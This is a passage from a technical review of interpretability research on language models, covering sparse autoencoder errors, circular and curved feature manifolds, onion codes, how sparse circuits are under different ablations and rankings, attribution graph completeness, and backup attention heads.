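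In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as L0 was fixed. It doesn't look like a collection of undiscovered sparse features. Suppose a vector v is a sum of features that are either 0 or 1, with directions at right angles and of length one. Then

‖v‖² = Σfᵢ² = Σfᵢ = v·Σdᵢ

so a linear function predicts the vector's squared length. This worked almost perfectly for whole activations and noticeably less well for the nonlinear error. New SAEs trained on the two parts of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, which is only a modest difference.

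A weak encoder explains little of the nonlinear error. Searching for better latents for each activation, with the dictionary and L0 fixed, reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The sparsity constraint may explain more, because the nonlinear part fell at a higher L0. Some of the nonlinear error could also come from the SAE itself, through the jumps at TopK cutoffs that Li studied. Nonlinear error is therefore poor evidence for dense computation in the model, even though both parts of the error affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

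### Features that need several dimensions

Any two one-dimensional features occupy a plane, so we need a way to tell when a plane contains a single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A location feature might reduce to latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed is reducible because only one breed is active at a time.

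Points around a circle don't reduce in either way. The coordinates aren't independent, because the horizontal one determines the vertical one except for its sign, and both are nonzero almost everywhere. Real features fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. An irreducible feature scores high on the first, which is the lowest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations, and low on the second, which is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line.

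"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles with their members in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of two scores that test whether a feature can be split into lower-dimensional ones.

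A circle in the activations doesn't mean the model uses it. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 correctly, and did much better on similar questions about months. In the early layers of these two models, replacing one day's circular coordinates with another's and setting the rest of the activation at that word to its average affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

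They also tried points inside and outside the circle that ordinary text may never produce. Mistral's answers depended on the angle, so the model can use more than the seven exact positions of the weekdays. This kind of test could distinguish the two versions of the postage network, but it isn't decisive here, because seven detectors that each covered a sector of the circle could give similar answers. Other results also suggest that the circle represents continuous time. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. According to *manifold steering*, a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B also form a rough circle. When the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday.

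A more detailed example comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model needs to track how many characters the line already contains. Its average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. Moving the activations along the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break, and removing these six dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next.

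Such a curve is a manifold, a shape on which position can vary continuously. This one has a single intrinsic dimension, the character count, but it bends through six dimensions. If 150 counts were placed along a straight line, either the vectors for the largest counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors stay about the same length. The model can also rotate the curve, and one attention head does this to align each count with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds strongly when a line is almost full.

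The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and its dictionary had ten latents for the character count. Each covered a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three were active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues consider the latents and the curve to be two descriptions of the same thing. They first found the mechanism through the latents, but describing the computation with latents takes many more parts and connections than describing it with the curve. They call this extra complexity a "complexity tax". A method designed to keep few latents active can therefore give a longer explanation than one that allows a curve.

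The latents can also be hard to understand one by one. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes SAE latents in open models that also respond to a limited range of positions, and notes that automatic descriptions often miss their role in counting. Even a simple curve can take many components to compute. In Claude, no single attention head produces the curve. Five heads in the first layer together give a good estimate of the count, and heads in the second layer refine that estimate.

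### How an SAE tiles a circle

A small calculation shows why an SAE divides a curve into pieces. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If two latents can be active, an ideal encoder reproduces every point exactly from the two nearest directions, with an average L1 of

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

If only one latent can be active, the best it can do is to project each point onto the nearest direction. The average squared error is then

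½ − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Average L1 with two active | Average squared error with one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Both numbers keep falling as we add latents, even though two coordinates are enough to describe the circle. The weekdays are an extreme case because there are only seven of them, so seven latents can reproduce their average positions exactly with one active at a time. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are also easy to interpret. But if a model adds two days by rotating the circle by about 103 degrees, the same rotation works for every weekday, while a description based on the seven latents needs a separate rule for each.

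Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to large SAEs. If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing a common manifold more finely, it may do that instead of learning rare features. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to n^−β. When β is larger than α, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. When β is smaller, it grows only as

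N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others needed only one latent, but an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, which nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7 based on how often Gemma Scope latents are active. However, the frequencies they measured fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative. Absorption and composition also make latent frequencies an unreliable guide to feature frequencies.

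Their experiments with artificial manifolds are more informative. On points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, SAEs could keep improving with more latents, up to at least 10,000 in the higher-dimensional cases. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, they stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a fixed threshold no longer picks out a fixed part of the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a latent that is active when x·d exceeds 0.9 covers points within 26 degrees of its direction d. It covers points within 63 degrees at radius 2 and is never active at radius 0.5. The weekday circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so the harmless case, in which distance varies, may be more realistic.

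There is also some direct evidence against runaway tiling. It would produce many live latents with almost the same direction as another live latent, and Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in much the same way.

Less extreme tiling is common, though. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at manifolds for concepts such as temperature, colour and years. The SAEs spread each manifold over many more latents than it has dimensions, and these latents were partly redundant. An efficient SAE would span the whole manifold with a small, fixed set of latents. In most of the SAEs, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, and others for years in a particular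 decade.

Tiling could add to the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, and it makes manifolds hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways to group the latents that belong to the same manifold. Grouping latents with similar directions worked poorly, while grouping them by which were active together, or never together, worked much better. The search that found the weekday circle relied on similar directions, so it may have missed many other manifolds.

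### Information stored in size

Circles and curves still lie in flat subspaces that a linear map can isolate. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that cannot be isolated this way. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. They then tested whether each position in the sequence had its own subspace by searching for subspaces they could swap between two sequences to exchange the tokens at chosen positions. The swaps worked 100% of the time in networks with 1,024 dimensions and never in those with 48 or 64, although the small networks could do the task almost perfectly.

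The small networks stored the tokens at different scales instead, much as the number 3.14 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 in one dimension. To read the second digit, you first have to subtract the 3, so no direction corresponds to "second digit". Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each layer has to be peeled off to reach the next. To test the idea, they subtracted one token's vector and added another's, both scaled for the token's position. This changed the intended token and left the rest of the sequence correct 83% of the time with 48 dimensions and 87% with 64.

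This result refutes the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but an onion code can still be sparse. In a simplified version, the state is a sum of at most nine token vectors from a set of 30 possible tokens, so a dictionary of token directions could describe it with few active latents. The exact strengths of those latents would encode the tokens' positions.

A sparsity penalty would be especially harmful to such a code. Suppose each token has half the strength of the one before and all the directions are at right angles. The last four of nine tokens then make up only 0.1% of the vector's squared norm, so an SAE could delete all four and still have an almost perfect reconstruction score.

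The best-known multidimensional features in large language models, the weekday circle and the character-count curve, are not onion codes. The recurrent networks developed separate subspaces for different positions once they had enough space, which suggests that onion codes are a response to a lack of space. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have far more to store. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation of the curve gives a better reason to doubt that language models rely on onion codes. Distinguishing many values by size alone requires a large range of sizes, which transformers handle badly, partly because their normalisation steps rescale activations. The nonlinear part of SAE error could contain onion codes, but its existence is not evidence that it does.

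### Few groups instead of few directions

A defender of sparsity can accept circles and curves and change the unit. In the version of superposition that Engels and colleagues propose for multidimensional features, an activation is a sum of contributions from many nearly perpendicular subspaces:

x = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here Vᵢ contains the directions of subspace i, and fᵢ is a short list of coordinates instead of a single number. In this model, called group sparsity, few subspaces are active at once, but all the coordinates within an active one may be nonzero. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar model in which the contributions come from a few manifolds.

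A penalty can express this assumption by adding up the lengths of the vectors fᵢ instead of the absolute values of their coordinates. For a point on a circle of radius 1, the penalty is √(f₁² + f₂²), which is 1 at every angle. Two directions are then enough, because dividing the circle among more latents doesn't lower the penalty. The average L1 in the earlier table was always above 1 and fell towards 1 as the number of latents grew. Tiling therefore results from penalising coordinates separately, and it doesn't show that the network itself computes densely.

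The evidence that models are sparse in groups is still limited. Finding a circle shows that a multidimensional feature exists, but it doesn't show that few such features are active at a time. Engels and colleagues regard their evidence as preliminary and don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Bhalla and colleagues say they don't claim that networks satisfy their model, and the synthetic data they tested it on were built to be sparse. Dense features can fit into the model as groups that are nearly always active, as long as there are only a few such groups.

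Without a limit on group size, the hypothesis is empty, because the whole activation space could count as a single group that is always active. With a limit of, say, six dimensions, it makes the testable prediction that the active groups will take up a small part of the space on new text. If an accurate description of a typical token in Gemma-2-2B needed 300 such groups, they could have up to 1,800 coordinates in total in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the description would hardly be sparse.

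Interventions could refute the claim that computation is sparse in groups, even if few groups were active. If it is true, researchers should be able to remove the inactive groups in any combination without changing the output much, as Bushnaq and colleagues require of unused weight components. They should also be able to move a point along one manifold and predict the effect from that manifold and the few others active at the time. If these predictions worked only after merging groups until each filled a large part of the space, the computation would be dense in groups as well as in directions.

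## How much of the network a circuit needs

If a network computes sparsely, a small part of it should be able to reproduce its output on a given text, whichever dictionary researchers use to describe its activations. They can look for that part by removing as much of the network as they can while still reproducing the output. Two studies from 2026 did this. One found that language models generally compute densely, while the other found that their circuits are sparse even at the level of individual neurons.

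### Counting edges on ordinary text

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model is needed to predict the next token of ordinary text. They used 13 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, and 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each about 20 words long.

They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are the residual stream vectors at each token position and layer. Each edge carries a vector that the model adds to a node. An MLP edge carries the MLP's output at one position, and a residual edge carries the stream forward from the previous step. An attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another. Every head has an edge for every such pair of tokens, so nearly all the edges are attention edges.

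Kervadec and colleagues ranked the edges by the L1 norm of the vector each one carries. They worked backwards from the final prediction, kept every connected edge above a threshold and set the rest to zero. Repeating this with 15 thresholds gave subgraphs ranging from very small to almost complete.

To measure the error, they compared the whole probability distribution over next tokens. If P(v) is the full model's probability for token v, and Pₛ(v) is the probability when only a share s of the edges remains, the error is

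ε(s) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Pₛ(v)|

This is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Computation density is the area under the curve of this error:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

The density would be 0.05 if the error fell linearly from 1 to 0 as the first tenth of the edges were restored, and 0.5 if it fell linearly over all of them.

The results were much closer to the second case. The error fell roughly linearly as the share of edges kept increased, and there was no size at which a small subgraph suddenly became good enough. In OLMo2-7B, about 30% of the edges recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass, which is often little more than the most likely token. Density also varied between texts. It was higher when the predicted word was rare and slightly higher when the model was uncertain. The models tended to agree on which texts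 were dense, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs.

These densities are upper estimates, because a better ranking might find a smaller subgraph that works as well. Kervadec and colleagues checked that their edges did better than random ones and that removing them damaged the predictions, but neither check shows that the ranking was close to the best possible. They also note that redundancy could make a model look dense.

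### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues, who found sparse circuits of neurons, studied a much narrower behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured the logit of the verb form that agrees with the subject ("have") minus the logit of the other form ("has"). They paired each sentence x with a counterpart x′ whose subject had the opposite grammatical number.

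They ranked neurons with a method called RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect on this metric m. If v(x) is the neuron's activation on sentence x, its attribution is

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

RelP multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the slope of the metric. An ordinary slope can mislead in a deep network because it holds only for tiny changes. RelP therefore computes the slope in an altered copy of the model, in which attention patterns, normalisation factors and the nonlinear factor in each neuron keep the values they have on the input sentence.

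One multiplication remains, because every MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. Suppose the values are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. Multiplying each value by the product's slope with respect to it gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves both so that the attributions add up to 6.

Arora and colleagues used the altered copy only to rank the neurons. They averaged the attributions over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They then tested the original model on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the circuit was about as sparse as one made of SAE latents.

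The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million such nodes. The circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

But this count covers only MLP neurons. All the attention heads remain intact and still process the remaining neurons' outputs. The comparison with SAEs can also understate the size of SAE circuits, since an SAE's whole reconstruction error can be included as a single node.

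The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or around 100 per neuron, to get just over 80% faithfulness. Their result is therefore good evidence that few neurons matter for this choice, but weaker evidence that few connections do.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the size of a circuit:

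| | Kervadec and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wikipedia fragments | Four sentence templates |
| What the circuit must reproduce | Probabilities of all next tokens | Difference between two logits |
| Replacement for removed parts | Zero | Average activation |
| Ranking | Magnitude | Estimated effect on the metric |
| Unit | Edge between token positions | Neuron at a token position |
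| Parts that always stay | None | Everything except MLP neurons |

The ranking probably explains most of the dense result, and the best evidence comes from the same research group. A few months later, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept the graph, the zero ablation and the error measure but chose edges differently. They scored each edge by dividing its magnitude by the total magnitude of all edges entering the same node, and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge available.

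Suppose one node receives vectors with magnitudes of 10 and 1, and another receives vectors with magnitudes of 1 and 0.1. A single threshold of 0.5 keeps both edges into the first node but only one into the second. Dividing each magnitude by the total for its node gives both nodes one edge at 91% and one at 9%. The old ranking could therefore keep many minor contributions to one node while cutting important contributions to another.

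With the new ranking, about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. The conclusion changed from "generally involves dense computation" to "pervasive sparsity". The set of models also changed, and the texts were twice as long. The number of attention edges grows with the square of the text's length. If the number of edges needed grows only in proportion to the length, doubling the length halves the share needed, which is far too little to explain a fall from about 30% to 0.1%.

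Arora and colleagues also compared rankings on the MIB benchmark, using edges between whole attention heads and MLPs. Their score is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and a line at perfect faithfulness. It is built like computation density, but uses a task metric instead of the full distribution. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, RelP scored 0.01, random edges scored 0.74 and a method called information flow routes scored 0.83. The model, task and ablation were the same each time, so the choice of ranking alone can make the same computation look very sparse or very dense.

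Kervadec and colleagues adapted information flow routes for their study, but they replaced the method's similarity score with magnitude because the original score worked poorly. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly test their ranking.

How much of the network a circuit needs also depends on the metric. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 8% and "is" 2%, and spreads the other 90% over different words. A circuit that gives "are" 4% and "is" 1% matches the model perfectly on logit difference, the measure Arora and colleagues used, because the ratio is still four to one. But if the circuit puts its other 95% on words to which the full model gives no probability, the total variation distance, which Kervadec and colleagues used, is 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

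In Kervadec and colleagues' later study, recovering about half of the probability mass took roughly ten times as many edges as recovering the top token, and recovering much more than 60% took another factor of about ten. The metric can't explain the dense result in the original study, though, because recovering even little more than the top token took far more edges there.

The choice of ablation can have an even more extreme effect. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 numbers, and only one of them varies across a researcher's dataset. If the researcher replaces the other 999 with their averages, the sum is exactly right, and the circuit contains one number. If the researcher replaces them with zeros, the sum is wrong unless the circuit keeps all 1,000. Mean ablation measures what the network needs to distinguish the inputs in the dataset, while zero ablation also counts everything that stays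 constant across them. In templated sentences, a lot stays constant, including the fact that a verb comes next.

Since zeros can also put a model into abnormal states, Kervadec and colleagues tried a milder version in their later study. They removed attention edges before normalising the head's weights, so that normalisation redistributed the removed weight to the remaining edges. They got similar results but did not try averages in place of zeros. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their own experiment with zero ablation and found that MLP neurons were still the sparsest of the bases they compared.

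### A small share of what?

The percentage of edges in a circuit can understate how much of the computation it includes. For a 50-token text and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph has about 1.3 million attention edges, but only 1,600 MLP edges and 3,200 residual edges. Kervadec and colleagues report that MLP edges make up about a fifth of the smallest subgraph that recovers the top token. If that subgraph has 0.1% of all edges, it contains around 260 MLP edges, or about one in six of the model's MLP edges. A subgraph with 1% of all edges could include every MLP and residual edge. Since each MLP edge includes every neuron in its layer, that subgraph could leave out 99% of the edges and still use every neuron in the model.

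Kervadec and colleagues therefore found sparsity mainly in attention. Computation inside the MLPs could still be dense, but their graph wouldn't show it because it treats each MLP as a single unit.

In another example of the same problem, Arora and colleagues found that circuits for the same task in the same model were about 100 times as large when they counted the numbers an MLP writes to the residual stream instead of its neurons. A likely reason is that the neurons are a privileged basis and the outputs are not, so an effect concentrated in one neuron spreads over many output coordinates.

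Researchers also choose how to count token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) report in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing methods for finding circuits assume the same circuit applies at every position. These methods therefore include a head at every position even if it matters only at the last token. Kervadec and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both count positions separately, so this choice does not explain their disagreement. It does make their percentages hard to compare with those from older circuits.

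It should be possible to measure how much each choice contributes, because Arora and colleagues and later Kervadec and colleagues both studied Llama 3.1 8B. One could start by measuring the 200-neuron circuit's total variation distance from the full model, which requires no new search. One could then replace averages with zeros, remove attention edges as well as neurons, and rank by magnitude instead of estimated effect. Finally, one could replace the templates with Wikipedia text and search for neurons that preserve the whole distribution. The effects may depend on the order of these changes, so the experiment should also be run in reverse, starting from the Wikipedia subgraphs. Neither group reports such a comparison.

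### From one task to the whole computation

A small circuit for subject–verb agreement is weak evidence by itself of how much of the network is active when the model makes a prediction. The circuit explains only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb. To predict the next word after "The secretaries near the cars", the model also has to estimate how likely a verb is, which verbs fit "secretaries", and how likely "and" or a comma is.

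Suppose each such distinction takes 200 neurons and no two distinctions share any. About 140 distinctions would then use 1% of the 2.75 million nodes in a six-token sentence, and 14,000 would use all of them. If the distinctions share most of their neurons, the total could stay small. Researchers could test this on one sentence by finding a circuit for each of many pairs of possible next words and counting how many different neurons appear as they add more pairs. If the count levelled off early, the whole prediction would be sparse on that sentence, but if it kept growing, the network would be sparse only for one distinction at a time.

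Kervadec and colleagues found some evidence of sharing, at the coarser level of heads and layers, when they compared their smallest adequate subgraphs for different texts. For a typical pair of texts, about half of the components that appeared in either subgraph appeared in both. Most of the subgraphs' edges were in the first half of the network. These subgraphs look more like general machinery for making a rough prediction than separate mechanisms for particular tasks, so they would not fit the usual idea of a circuit well.

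Some narrow computations seem to pass through very few parts of the network. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, their method found 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the group of neurons for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

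*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a more distributed mechanism. Its final circuit has 189 attention heads and passes a completeness test within the layers where the mechanism operates. No single head contributes more than 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability) to the answer's strength of 1.3 nats, so at least seven heads must contribute. The paper therefore reports populations of heads and doesn't claim to have a minimal set.

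A circuit may also fail when the task changes slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this by finding circuits on one version of a task and evaluating them on others. One circuit, found on name-completion sentences with two people, kept 5% of GPT-2's edges, selected by a gradient-based ranking. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But the circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85. These results are clear evidence that the circuits were inadequate, but not that the two versions of the task need different ones.

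### Formal tests of published circuits

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still fall well short of what researchers mean by a mechanism. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
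- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the right circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models:

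| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, the name circuit and the year circuit, are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The other two trained circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Both published circuits were therefore too large by the minimality standard, though the equivalence and independence tests suggest they were also missing something.

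The equivalence test is strict. If the full model favoured the right name by 4 logits on every input and the circuit favoured it by 3.9, the circuit would fail because it always did slightly worse, even though it reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss real differences or dependence.

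They also found that the name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, so the circuits were far from arbitrary. But the effect of removing a circuit depended on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than removing only the circuit. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation.

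Most later papers have adopted the comparison with random subgraphs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits did better than all 100 random edge sets of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in four models at the smallest size that reached 85% faithfulness. Random circuits of that size scored at least 85 percentage points lower, and repeating the search on different examples found mostly the same edges.

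These checks are useful but easy to pass. In a network with millions of edges, a random set of edges is unlikely to contain even one complete route from the input to the answer, so a circuit can beat it by a wide margin and still omit most of the mechanism. The faithfulness scale also needs checking, because random circuits don't always score 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that they scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on its measure for two sets of exam questions, as did the rest of the network once the circuit was removed.

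A random network is a stricter control than a random set of edges. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) searched for circuits in speech models, using gradient descent to learn which weights and edges to keep. In HuBERT, a circuit with 7.6% of the weights and 3.3% of the edges identified 15 vowels with 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full model with a newly trained output layer.

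When Wei and colleagues ran the same search on a HuBERT model with random weights, they found a circuit with 77% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing. The search must have created most of that ability by choosing which random weights to keep. The trained model's circuit was 12 percentage points more accurate, which is evidence that the search also finds something from HuBERT's training. But the small size of that circuit is no evidence that HuBERT computes vowels sparsely. Drori's circuit for a nonsensical task raised the same problem in weight-sparse models.

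### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs explain one prediction on one prompt and include explicit nodes for whatever the explanation misses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* using a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

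The strictest test is to replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and run the model. In an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they excluded those that the original model got wrong or was more than 80% confident about. Errors also build up, since each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

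For an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors on the prompt back in as error nodes and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring what share of each node's input comes from something other than an error, with more weight for nodes that matter more. The ideal completeness score is 1, unlike the ideal value for the completeness of a circuit.

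For example, suppose 90% of the input to the output node comes from a single latent and 10% from an error node. Suppose also that 70% of that latent's input comes from the tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The completeness score is the weighted average (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7)/1.9, or about 0.81. A graph can therefore have a completeness score of about 0.8 even when more than a third of the influence on the output begins in unexplained errors.

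In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37. Separate transcoders form longer chains of latents, so errors can enter at more points.

These scores are for full graphs, which are too large to read. Pruning makes the graphs smaller, but the removed nodes then count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues don't score the even smaller diagrams in the paper, which omit necessary but uninteresting parts.

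Errors can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. In a graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Circuits made of SAE latents also depend on error nodes. Shi, Li and colleagues note in their survey of superposition that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

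The scores also omit the attention patterns, because the graph treats them as fixed. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the main step in the computation, which is how the model attends to the earlier "Sally". This omission doesn't lower the completeness score.

A graph can also be nearly complete and describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in the original model and in the version that the graph describes, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably in later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which also applies to their own graphs of weight components. An attribution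 graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

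## Backup components and rival circuits

Even a faithful circuit may not be the mechanism the network uses. If the network has several ways to produce the same output, the smallest circuit needs to include only one of them.

### Two routes to one output

The simplest version of the two-route network is an OR gate. Its output is on if component A or component B is on, and both are on for every input of interest. Removing either component alone leaves the output on, so each gets a score of zero. The output turns off only when both are removed. The smallest sufficient circuit contains only one of them.

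A method like ACDC would delete whichever component it tested first and keep the other, so its circuit would depend on the order of the tests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, blame such OR gates for circuits that are incomplete and differ between runs. They contrast them with AND gates, which need both inputs, and ADDER gates, which add their inputs together. If the output is 1 with both components on, and each contributes half in the ADDER gate, the effects are:

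| Gate | Loss from removing A alone | Loss from removing both | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who removed every component and then restored them one at a time would therefore find both A and B without testing any pairs. But this doesn't work when each route has several parts. If the output is on when A and B are both on, or when C and D are both on, removing any one component changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one after removing all four. An experimenter would have to remove a pair such as A and C, or restore a pair such as A and B.

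The number of such joint tests grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. If four heads can each do the same job, no test that removes three or fewer heads will reveal this redundancy.

Trained networks contain such interactions. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers trained on two algorithmic tasks and found a group of early components that seemed unimportant when tested individually. Removing them together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from the individual results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain that a single component's score can mislead because it includes interactions with other components as well as the component's own effect. In GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, this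 hides some conditionally important components and exaggerates the importance of others.

### Heads that take over

Researchers studying that same circuit were the first to see a language model compensate for missing parts. Wang and colleagues had found three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They removed all three at once to check whether other heads did the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers". Four behaved much like the original three, and the others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

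Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name, came within 0.1, so it was better on size and faithfulness alone. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its performance. The larger circuit did better on this test but was also incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the larger circuit's logit difference differ from the model's by up to 3.09.

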